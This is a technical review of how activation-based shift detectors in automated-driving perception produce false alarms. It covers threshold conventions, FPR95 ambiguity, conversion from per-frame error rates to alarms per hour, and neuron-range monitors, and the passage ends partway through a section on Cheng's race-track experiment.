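# False-alarm rates of activation-based shift detectors on real driving data

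## How activation-based detectors raise alarms, and how false alarms are counted

Automated vehicles use neural networks for perception, the task of identifying cars, pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs in camera images and lidar sweeps (clouds of laser range measurements). These networks learn from labelled recordings and tend to be less accurate on scenes that look different from those recordings. A shift detector runs alongside the network, scores how much each input differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An activation-based shift detector computes this score from a neural network's activations, the values its units ("neurons") take for a given input, rather than from raw pixels.

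In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) report that the default reaction to an alarm in complex systems is often to hand control to a human driver or trigger emergency braking. They note that a handover can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that braking may be unsafe on a highway. A false alarm, meaning one raised while perception is still good enough for the driving task, can therefore make driving less safe.

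Most published error rates are per image, whereas a driver or remote operator experiences alarms per hour. Converting one to the other depends on what the experimenter counted as an error, which threshold they used, and how flagged frames cluster in time. Tests on still images cannot measure that clustering.

### From camera frame to alarm

A frame from a forward-facing camera enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each computing new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. Early layers hold fine visual detail, and later ones hold something closer to an interpretation of the scene. The detector copies the activations of one or more layers and usually condenses them into a list of numbers called the feature vector.

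Before deployment, the developers pass the training images through the same layers and keep a summary of the resulting vectors. On the road, the detector compares each new vector with that summary and produces a single score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, write the last step as a rule:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (OOD)} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (ID)} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

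Here $S(x)$ is the score of input $x$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold. In-distribution (ID) inputs are like the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike it, as each experiment defines the two.

The activations can come from a network other than the perception network. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used general-purpose image networks, partly because a carmaker may not have access to the internals of a supplier's perception system. Their best set-ups produced vectors of 512 to 1,536 numbers per image. But two networks can learn different features even from the same training data, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, so a separate network may react strongly to a change that barely affects the perception network.

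Three kinds of score recur in the driving experiments:

- **Distance or density.** The score measures how far the new vector lies from the training vectors, or how thinly they populate its neighbourhood. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)}$, where $v$ is the new vector, $\mu$ the training mean and $\Sigma$ the training covariance. It measures distance in units of the training data's own spread in each direction, so a small departure counts for a lot where the training data hardly varied.
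- **Neuron ranges.** The developers record the lowest and highest value that each neuron took during training, often separately for several clusters of examples, and the detector flags a vector that falls outside all the resulting boxes. Some versions store only which neurons were on or off.
- **A classifier trained on errors.** A second, smaller model learns from examples in which perception failed. *TRIM* (2026), for instance, condenses the activations of a lidar object detector into five statistics per channel, follows them over successive frames and predicts whether the detector is missing an object.

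The threshold gets far less attention than the score. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, observe that papers typically require only a threshold at which the monitor accepts a high proportion of ID data. In their own experiments, they combined 24 monitors, nine kinds of threat (new object classes, image corruptions, deliberate attacks) and four ways of assembling the tuning data, for 864 runs in all. They at first tuned each threshold to maximise the F1 score, a standard compromise between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. In 116 runs, the resulting threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test image, which Dang and colleagues attribute to imbalanced tuning sets. The tasks were small-image classification, not driving, but the problem is general, because rejecting everything can earn a high F1 score when most of the tuning data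 should be rejected.

### Which alarms count as false

Imagine a car whose perception network learned from dry, daytime city streets. Its detector can go off on three quite different occasions.

An alarm can have three causes. The first is an ordinary daytime frame that happens to score high. Scores vary even among familiar scenes, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them flags the other 5%. The second is a real change that doesn't degrade perception, such as freshly repainted lane markings or a low sun. An alarm in this case is a nuisance alarm. The third is a change that does degrade perception, such as fog thick enough to hide pedestrians, and developers want the detector to raise an alarm for it.

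Covariate shift is a change in how scenes look while the kinds of object stay the same, as when road markings are repainted or the sun is low. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Semantic shift is the appearance of kinds of object that were absent from the training labels. Both differ from leaving the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. In the review's traffic-sign example, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it even if the training set hardly contains one. Nuisance alarms are a problem because many of them occur inside the ODD, where the vehicle has no reason to stop.

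Researchers disagree about how to score them. Keser and colleagues treat every frame from their fog, night, rain and snow collections as OOD, so an alarm on any of them is a success whether or not perception had trouble. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view in what they call full-spectrum detection, where a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog and flagging it is a mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, drop the ID/OOD labels altogether and ask whether the monitored network got the answer right. They call an input "out of model scope" if it did not. The three schemes grade the same alarm differently:

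| Scoring scheme | Alarm on a foggy frame that perception handles | Alarm on a familiar frame that perception gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keser and colleagues | correct | false alarm |
| Zhang and colleagues (full-spectrum) | false alarm | false alarm |
| Guérin and colleagues | false alarm | correct |

Only the last scheme comes close to measuring what matters in a vehicle. An example from Guérin and colleagues shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of thumbnail photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the brightness was doubled and to 55.2% when it was tripled. A detector that flagged every image of doubled brightness would be perfect when scored as OOD detection, but about four out of five of its alarms would be on images that the classifier got right.

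In a more recent object-detection experiment, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*) trained a network to find runways in synthetic aerial images and attached three monitors to it. One used neuron ranges, another checked four properties of the raw image, such as brightness and saturation, and the third checked only whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within the ODD. Dario and colleagues report an "availability cost", the share of all images that a monitor rejected although the network had been right. On the normal test images, the network was right 79.8% of the time and the neuron-range monitor had an availability cost of 6.6%. The monitor flagged about 8% of the images the network had got right, and roughly six in ten of its alarms were false.

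Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog. At the heaviest setting, the network was still right on 70.7% of images. The image-property monitor rejected about 94% of those, along with nearly all of the errors, which in effect switches the system off. The neuron-range monitor rejected only about 13% of the images the network got right, but it caught just 27% of the errors. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such conditions are rare and their landing system was meant only for clear weather. That argument is weaker for a road vehicle, which has to drive in bad weather regularly.

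For tasks more complicated than image classification, whether a network's output counts as right depends on the definition used. Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was below 0.7, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.5. A stricter threshold counts more outputs as wrong, so some alarms that would have been false count as correct. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives, so a monitor that catches this error may stop the car unnecessarily.

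### The two meanings of FPR95

Two summary figures dominate the literature. The first is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. It has a simple reading, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) states as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

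AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input scores as more unusual than a randomly drawn ID input, with a tie counted as half. A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

The second figure is FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". It is the share of the negative class misclassified as positive when the threshold is set to recognise 95% of the positive class correctly. However, papers disagree on which class is positive.

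Zhang and colleagues treat OOD data as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged at that threshold. This is a false-alarm rate if one accepts their definition of normal.

Keser and colleagues treat in-distribution (ID) frames as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal frames, which fixes the false-alarm rate on those frames at 5% for every detector they tested. Their FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) frames that the detector misses at that threshold. Several detectors reached an FPR95 of 0 on synthetic rain, so they flagged every rainy frame, but they still raised false alarms on 5% of clear frames.

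The 5% false-alarm rate holds only for the images used to set the threshold. It can be much higher or lower on images from a different city or camera.

Recent papers use both conventions. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the rate at which ID samples are mistaken for OOD, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the probability that an OOD example is mistaken for ID. Some papers mix the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD samples as positive but describes its FPR95 as measured where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Lower is better under both conventions, so the arrows in a results table don't show which one a paper uses, and the reader has to check which class the 95% refers to. Converting one version into the other requires the full curve, because the two numbers generally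 agree only when the ID and OOD score distributions are mirror images of each other.

### From flagged frames to alarms per hour

Call the share of harmless frames that a detector flags the frame false-alarm rate, $r$. If the camera delivers $F$ frames a second and flagged frames arrive in bursts averaging $b$ frames, then an hour of harmless driving produces

$$\text{false alarm events per hour} = \frac{3600 \, F \, r}{b}$$

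An alarm event here is a run of flagged frames close enough together that a person would experience them as one alarm. At 10 frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. With its built-in 5% rate, Keser and colleagues' threshold would flag 1,800 of them. If those frames came in bursts of 20 (two seconds), there would be 90 alarms an hour, or one every 40 seconds.

| Frame false-alarm rate | Flagged frames per hour | Alarm events per hour, in bursts of 20 |
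|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 90 |
| 1% | 360 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1.8 |
| 0.056% | 20 | 1 |
| 0.003% | 1 | 0.05 |

The burst length is the weakest part of this calculation. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and how long they stay high depends on the cause. A 5% false-alarm rate amounts to three minutes per hour, which could be one long alarm during a stretch of glare or 1,800 separate brief alarms. Most of the published rates come from collections of unrelated still images, which can't be used to tell these cases apart.

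A low per-frame false-alarm rate can still mean many alarms an hour. *LSRE* (2025) reports one of the few tests on continuous driving. Its classifier reads a network's internal features to spot dangerous traffic situations, so it is related to shift detectors but is not one itself. In 30 minutes of uneventful driving in CARLA, a driving simulator, it wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames, or 0.98% after a filter smoothed the signal over time. *LSRE* presents the filtered signal as stable enough for practical use. At an assumed 10 frames a second, 0.98% is about 350 flagged frames an hour. If these came in bursts of 20, there would be about 18 alarms an hour, though the filter may well produce fewer and longer ones.

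For detectors that score individual objects, the false-alarm rate per box must be converted to a rate per frame. The neuron-range monitor of Dario and colleagues, for example, examines the activations behind each box that the network draws. Their images contained one runway each, but a city street may contain ten road users. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of boxes independently, a frame with ten boxes has a 40% chance of at least one false flag. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 also leave out unknown objects for which the network draws no box, and asks whether the two metrics are enough to judge such detectors in safety-critical use.

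Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when degraded perception is rare. Suppose perception is degraded in 1% of frames, and a detector flags 95% of those frames and 5% of the rest. In an hour of 36,000 frames, it correctly flags 342 and wrongly flags 1,782, so 84% of the flagged frames are false alarms.

### Why AUROC is silent about low rates

At 10 frames per second, one falsely flagged frame an hour is a frame false-alarm rate of 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003%. AUROC averages the share of dangerous frames a detector catches over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.003% can contribute at most 0.00003 to it. Two detectors could therefore have the same AUROC to four decimal places even if, within that range, one caught every dangerous frame and the other caught none.

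A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most OOD frames when its threshold is set to flag only one normal frame an hour. For a rough calculation, assume that the scores of normal and OOD frames follow bell curves of equal width. At that threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, which would top many benchmark tables, catches about 23% of OOD frames, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 4%. Catching 95% would require an AUROC of about 0.99997, which a results table would round to 1.00. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, and if normal driving produces more extreme scores than the curve predicts, the true detection rates are lower.

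*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, makes the same criticism on experimental grounds, noting that a deployed detector uses a single threshold and raises a false alarm for every clean score above it. On the benchmark's harder anomalies, rankings by AUROC, FPR95 and detection delay put different detectors first.

Test sets are also too small to measure such rates directly. Keser and colleagues drew their normal test frames from the 500-image validation set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The built-in 5% amounts to 25 of those images. A single false alarm in 500 images is a rate of 0.2%, the lowest above zero that can be measured with this set, and at 10 frames a second that rate means 72 flagged frames an hour.

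## Why detectors tuned on artificial shifts react to harmless changes

A detector with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate in familiar scenes may flag a far larger share of harmless frames when the road has fresh paint or the sun is low. The usual tuning methods do little to prevent this because the tuning data contain no images that look different but still count as normal.

### What the tuning rewards

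To choose which layer of a perception network to monitor, a developer might add artificial fog to copies of clean daytime images, compute a score from each layer and keep the layer with the best AUROC. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image but leaves the same cars and pedestrians in it, so a layer that responds to contrast scores much better than one that responds mainly to objects. The developer therefore picks the contrast layer and can't tell from these images that it also reacts to harmless changes in contrast. Using a second dataset instead of fog has much the same effect, because the camera, lighting and streets usually differ too. Setting the threshold afterwards doesn't help either, because developers set it on clean images.

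Keser and colleagues tested seven established OOD scores on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. On artificial fog, GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, reached an AUROC of 0.98, while the next best reached 0.69. A developer who tuned on fog would therefore have chosen GradNorm, but on street scenes into which a generative model had painted foreign objects, its AUROC was 0.45, the lowest of the seven and slightly worse than chance. GradNorm did come first again, with 0.80, on photographs of real obstacles in the road, but those are separate recordings and may differ from the training images in more than the obstacle.

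*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) shows more directly that a detector can win the standard test with almost no information about what an image contains. Yang, Zhou and Liu built a deliberately crude detector from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They recorded only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which describe an image's style and carry very little information about which digit it shows. They then fitted a probability density to these values and used it as the score. In the standard test, which requires separating digits from letters, clothing, textures and photographs, this score reached an AUROC of 0.998 on letters and clothing and above 0.999 on the rest, beating all four established detectors in the comparison.

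### A worked example with the Mahalanobis distance

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum:

$$D^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{v_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the training spread of feature $i$. Suppose the training images all come from bright, dry days, so a feature that follows overall brightness has a spread of only 0.1. If a low sun moves this feature by 0.5, or five spreads, it adds 25 to the squared distance. In another frame, an unfamiliar object moves an object-related feature by two of its own spreads, which adds only 4. The formula has no term for how much a feature matters to driving. Brightness gets a large weight because it varied little on the days when the training images were recorded.

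Whether an extra 25 sets off an alarm depends on how many features the detector sums over, because each one contributes some noise of its own. For independent, bell-shaped features, a threshold that accepts 95% of training-like frames lies at about 18 with 10 features and at about 566 with 512 features. The share of frames flagged then works out as follows:

| Features in the vector | Training-like frames | Brightness feature moved (+25) | Object feature moved (+4) |
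|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 96% | 21% |
| 512 | 5% | 19% | 6% |

With 512 features, the shortest vector among Keser and colleagues' best set-ups, a single displaced feature has less effect, but the brightness change still nearly quadruples the frame false-alarm rate, to about 7,000 flagged frames an hour at 10 frames a second. A change in the light is also unlikely to move just one feature. If the low sun moved 20 of the 512 features by three standard deviations each, it would add 180 to the squared distance, and the detector would flag almost every frame. Real activations are correlated and don't follow bell curves, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

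### Repainted markings, a low sun and a new car model

Repainted lane markings are brighter than worn ones and have sharper edges. If the training roads mostly had worn markings, the features that respond to edges and contrast near the road surface will vary little in the training data. New markings will then push those features well outside their usual range, even though the fresh paint should, if anything, make lane detection easier.

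No published experiment seems to measure alarms on repainted markings. The closest evidence comes from detectors that mark unusual pixels within a street scene. In *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023), unfamiliar fences set off false positives. So did paintings on the road or sidewalk, though less often than with PEBAL, an earlier method. *ATTA* (2023) reports that on rural roads, earlier detectors often mistook differences in surface material, colour and wear for anomalies. Both papers support the idea that harmless markings and surfaces can raise a detector's score. Neither gives a false-alarm rate for whole frames, and PEBAL scores the network's outputs, not its hidden activations.

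A low sun can cause harmless and harmful changes that are similar to each other. Long shadows and warm light may leave perception intact, but glare can hide a pedestrian. The nearest published test is the synthetic lens flare in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, who counted every flare image as OOD. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, their 16 published combinations of feature network and density model flagged between 12% and 95% of the flare images. The combination that flagged 95% is the best by their scoring, but it would also raise the most nuisance alarms if the perception network still worked correctly on those images. The comparison doesn't establish whether it did.

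*The Constant Eye* (2026) provides better test material. It uses a generative model to restyle real driving images as sunrise, sunset, dappled light and seven other appearances, with almost no change to the geometry of the scene. The full set has 69,120 images. It is meant for testing complete driving systems, but running a detector on the sunrise and sunset images and counting the alarms where perception still worked would give a nuisance-alarm rate for low sun.

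A new car model with an unfamiliar body shape or pattern of lights changes the activations for that object but not for the rest of the frame. A score for the whole frame may hardly change, whereas one computed for each detected object could jump. Whether the shift is semantic depends on how coarse the labels are. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class for it, but the classifier may have learned "animal" rather than "dog", in which case the cat is an animal that looks different. Similarly, a new electric car is an ordinary member of the class "car".

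Direct evidence is again missing. *LARAD* (2026), a road-anomaly detector, wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, and its designers attribute the errors to textures and layouts that were missing from the training scenes. Many drivers would want a warning about a carriage, which differs from an ordinary car much more than a new hatchback model does.

### Tests that count changed-looking images as normal

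Full-spectrum tests penalise these alarms, at least for everyday images. Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced them in the same 2022 paper. Their detectors had to accept the 10,000 test digits from the training collection, 9,298 digits from a second collection, USPS, and 26,032 digits from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The detectors still had to reject letters and clothing shown on the same plain background as the training digits.

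The AUROC of the energy score, which merges all of a classifier's outputs into one number, fell from 0.995 to 0.316, so the score usually ranked a letter as more normal than a digit. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell less, from 0.959 to 0.698. Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score that divides the overall probability of an image's features by the probability of its style, which should cancel out the style. Its AUROC fell only from 0.939 to 0.885 against letters and clothing, but from 0.942 to 0.697 against textures and photographs, so cancelling the style is at best a partial fix.

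Another of their tests is closer to a change of camera. They trained a network on chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank, then tested whether the detectors accepted X-rays from two other sources (only 375 images in total) as normal while rejecting bone X-rays and CT scans. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.800 and the energy detector scored 0.455.

Zhang and colleagues moved the test to ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. To the normal test images they added 10,000 artificially corrupted ones, a set of drawings and other renditions, and a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected. They had tuned each detector's settings for the best AUROC on ordinary validation images and used the added images only in the final test. Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 0.10 on the OOD images hardest to tell from ImageNet.

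Photographs of new classes often come from a different source than the normal ones, so a detector can spot them by their look. *ImageNet-OOD* addresses this flaw with 31,807 OOD images in 637 new classes, taken from the same parent collection as the normal images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky spent 26 hours checking by hand that the classes were distinct. They ran nine detectors on 13 networks. When sketches of known classes replaced the normal photographs, every detector did worse than chance at telling them from the new classes.

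| Test | Detector | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, changed-looking images count as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Yang, Zhou and Liu | Energy score | 0.995 | 0.316 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.959 | 0.698 |
| ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues | Classifier's confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| | MOS (groups related classes) | 0.729 | 0.662 |
| ImageNet-OOD with sketches, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky | Classifier's confidence | 0.798 | 0.464 |
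| | Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.307 |

The last row means that the Mahalanobis detector scored a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown object about 69% of the time. The figure was 56% when artificially corrupted photographs replaced the sketches.

One objection to counting these alarms as false is that a classifier trained on photographs may well fail on sketches, in which case a safety engineer wants an alarm. This objection applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier was right on 76.2% of the ordinary test images but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum set. The classifier was wrong on nearly half of the images where an alarm counted as a mistake.

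Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky rescored their experiment, counting an image as normal only if the network classified it correctly. The simplest detector, which uses the classifier's own confidence, then recovered to between 0.76 and 0.81 on the three kinds of changed image. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between activations, reached only 0.51 to 0.58. The classifier's errors therefore explain much of the drop for the confidence detector but little of it for the Mahalanobis detector.

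Two smaller experiments in the same paper help explain this reaction. In one, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier stayed correct and 98% confident, but a detector called ViM, which had ranked the photograph as more normal than 99% of the new-class images before the zoom, ranked it as more normal than only 62% of them afterwards. This is a single picture, chosen as an illustration. The other experiment used five untrained networks with random weights, so there was no training distribution for images to depart from. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images as OOD and noisy images as normal, while their detection of new-class photographs was close to chance. At least part of the reaction to appearance therefore comes from how a network processes images even before training.

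### Newer results, and the gap on driving images

Papers such as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use the full-spectrum test, and detectors still score low on data whose appearance has changed. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), seven existing detectors had average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.72 on covariate-shifted test data. The OOD images included house numbers, scenes and textures.

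Two other recent results limit this argument. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) measured how well detectors pick up a change in appearance alone. For shifts close to ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes, most AUROCs lay between 0.54 and 0.59. For larger shifts, the Mahalanobis distance and two related methods reached 0.85 to 0.87. If detector scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold flags 5% of normal images, the small shifts would raise the flagged share to only 7–9% and the large ones to 43–48%. A slight change of scene may therefore add little to the alarm rate, although at 10 frames a second, the rise from 5% to 7–9% still means roughly 600 to 1,500 more flagged frames per hour in the changed conditions.

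The other result suggests that a broader training set helps. *ClusterMine* (2025) tested detectors built on a network trained on captioned images. Their average AUROCs stayed at 0.89 to 0.93 when sketches counted as normal, and at 0.84 to 0.92 when renditions did. The OOD images differ from those in *ImageNet-OOD*, so the two papers' figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they trained the classifier with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each image. One detector's full-spectrum AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.697. Both findings fit the worked example, in which a wider training spread makes the same change in brightness count for less.

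There seem to be no full-spectrum results on driving images yet. Driving studies tend to count changes in weather or light as OOD instead. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) does this for fog, rain, snow and darkness, and reports as a weakness that some methods designed to find small unknown objects struggle to detect these conditions. That insensitivity could be an advantage in a car that has to drive in the rain.

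A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 has a similar design. It compares nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The OOD samples were made with three weather transformations and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes meant to mislead a network. Distance-based detectors performed best overall, followed by density-based ones. The benchmark reports AUROC, F1 scores at five thresholds and running time, among other measures.

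This design can show which detectors separate altered images from unaltered ones, and how much that depends on the threshold. Converting an F1 score into a frame false-alarm rate, however, requires further data. The design also can't reveal nuisance alarms, because it counts every weather-altered image as OOD, so a detector gets credit for flagging light rain that perception handles easily. Full-spectrum scoring might rank the detectors quite differently. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the two purely distance-based detectors scored lowest of the nine once sketches counted as normal, although on digits the Mahalanobis distance held up better than the output-based scores.

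### Should a detector report every shift?

Some researchers would not call an alarm on a low sun a mistake. They think the detector should report that conditions have changed, and another component should decide whether the change matters. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) explicitly takes this position. Its monitor is meant to identify departures from normal operating conditions, not to predict whether a particular detection is right. There is a good safety argument for this. If nobody has tested the perception network under a low sun, its apparent success so far is weak evidence that it will detect the next pedestrian. Developers also want to know about harmless novelties so that they can collect them for training.

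*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first looks for gaps in the area that the network recognises as road, then uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to check what each gap contains and discard plausible false positives. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) labels unfamiliar objects in a driving simulator as harmful or harmless. Its test set has 1,043 harmful objects and 16,268 harmless ones, so if a detector reported every unfamiliar object, 94% of its reports would be of harmless ones. The ratio on real roads will be different, because the researchers chose which objects to place in the simulator.

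Having a detector flag shifts and a second component judge which ones matter is reasonable for a log that engineers read later. It is much harder to defend when the alarm goes straight to a driver or triggers braking, because then there is no second component. Where there is one, somebody has to tune it on harmless changes, a step the first detector's developers skipped. Detectors trained on perception errors include this judgement in the score itself.

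The second component also needs more information than the score. In the worked example, the low sun added 25 to the squared distance and the unfamiliar object added 4. A component that receives only the total cannot distinguish the two, and if it ignores increases of up to 25 to tolerate the sun, it will also ignore the object. CLIP can help in the road-aware system because it processes the image again.

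## Neuron-range monitors on a test track and in object detectors

The Mahalanobis distance adds up departures across all features, so many small ones can trigger an alarm together. A neuron-range monitor uses a blunter rule, raising an alarm as soon as one neuron takes a value outside its training range. This rule takes little compute, is easy to explain to a certification body and requires no assumptions about how activations are distributed. However, it also triggers false alarms on ordinary frames when nothing about the road has changed.

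### Building the monitor

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes the construction as a loop over the training data:

1. Choose a layer close to the network's output. Give each neuron $j$ in it an empty range, with lower limit $L_j = \infty$ and upper limit $U_j = -\infty$.
2. Pass every training frame through the network. Whenever a neuron's value lies below $L_j$ or above $U_j$, move that limit to the new value.
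3. On the road, pass each new frame through the same layers and raise an alarm if any neuron's value is below its $L_j$ or above its $U_j$.

An alarm means that some neuron left the range of values it took in training, but perception may still be working correctly. Because the monitor accepts every training frame by construction, its false-alarm rate on the training data is zero, however often it goes off later.

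Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, described an older variant that records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off, which turns each image into a string of bits. The monitor stores the strings from correctly classified training images and raises an alarm at any other string. To make it less strict, they let a new string differ from a stored one in a few bits.

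A stop-sign monitor tested on German traffic signs read 21 of the 84 neurons in one layer. With one bit per neuron, there are about two million possible patterns, so an ordinary image can easily produce one that no training image did.

| Bits allowed to differ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network got wrong | False alarms, as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 10.1% | 29.6% |
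| 1 | 15.0% | 19.4% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 41.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 54.5% | 2.1% |

The last column follows from the other two. The published percentages would fit a test of 240 images. In that case, the strictest monitor caught eight errors and raised 71 false alarms, while the most tolerant one caught six and raised five. Catching two fewer errors to avoid 66 false alarms is a good trade, but the test still used images of single signs, with no intended change in conditions. The paper also recommends choosing the tolerance on validation images, the same kind of data that produced these figures, so 2.1% is probably optimistic for new images.

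### How often an ordinary frame leaves the ranges

Suppose a developer recorded the ranges on $n$ training frames, and a new frame is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ frames is equally probable. Each frame is then equally likely to hold the highest value of a given neuron. The new frame therefore exceeds the recorded maximum with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, and it falls below the recorded minimum with the same probability at most. One neuron leaves its range with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. For a monitor that reads $d$ neurons, adding up the probabilities gives

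$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

With 10,000 training frames and 100 neurons, the monitor flags up to 2% of frames, or 720 an hour at 10 frames a second. The actual rate is lower if the same few frames produce many of the neurons' highest and lowest values, or if the neurons are often zero and never negative, since they can then only exceed their upper limit.

More training data lowers the bound, but slowly. If the training frames come from $m$ hours of driving at the same frame rate, the bound is about $2d/m$ flagged frames an hour. A monitor with 100 neurons would need 200 hours of recordings to guarantee no more than one flagged frame an hour on average, and one with 1,024 neurons would need about 2,000 hours.

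Even these figures are too generous, because frames from one drive are not independent. Ten thousand frames at 10 a second cover 17 minutes of driving, quite possibly with the sun in one position. A frame from the following morning isn't exchangeable with them. Treating whole drives as exchangeable is more reasonable, and the same argument then applies to each drive's highest and lowest values. With $D$ training drives, a new drive contains at least one out-of-range frame with probability at most $2d/(D+1)$. For 100 neurons and 50 drives, this bound is almost 4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to one drive in ten would take 1,999 training drives. Recording more frames on the same 50 drives wouldn't change the bound.

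In their tutorial on these monitors, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe two common remedies. One adds a small buffer to both ends of each range, and the other tolerates a few neurons out of range. The second helps more when neurons leave their ranges separately than when they leave together. Suppose the monitor in the example with a 2% bound alarms only when at least two neurons are out of range. If the neurons were independent, the rate would fall to about 0.02%, or 7 flagged frames an hour. If they move together, the guarantee only improves from 2% to 1%. A change in the light will usually shift many neurons at once, so this remedy removes isolated flukes much better than it removes nuisance alarms.

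A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate directly by leaving one drive out of the training data, rebuilding the ranges and counting the flagged frames in that drive. The developer then repeats this for every other drive. The reported results of the range-monitor experiments below include no such test.

### Cheng's race track

Cheng, then at the car-parts maker DENSO, tested range and on-off monitors on a laboratory race track. The monitored network turned camera images into waypoints for the vehicle to follow. Earlier monitors of this kind had done well on standard image datasets, but those on the track raised many false alarms, which Cheng attributes to factors such as slight changes in lighting over the day. The training data was good enough for the perception network but not for a monitor with few false alarms. Widening the ranges with validation data did not solve the problem.

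In this experiment, a false alarm is a warning raised while the vehicle is inside its operational design domain and nothing unusual is happening. Cheng calls a false-alarm rate such as 1% unacceptable for automated driving. The 2023 tutorial gives 10 frames a second as a realistic rate for a perception module, and at that speed 1% is 360 flagged frames an hour.

Cheng's repair widens the ranges. For each training frame, it lets every value at an earlier layer (or every pixel) vary by up to $\Delta$ in either direction, calculates the interval of values each monitored neuron could then take, and records that interval instead of a single value.

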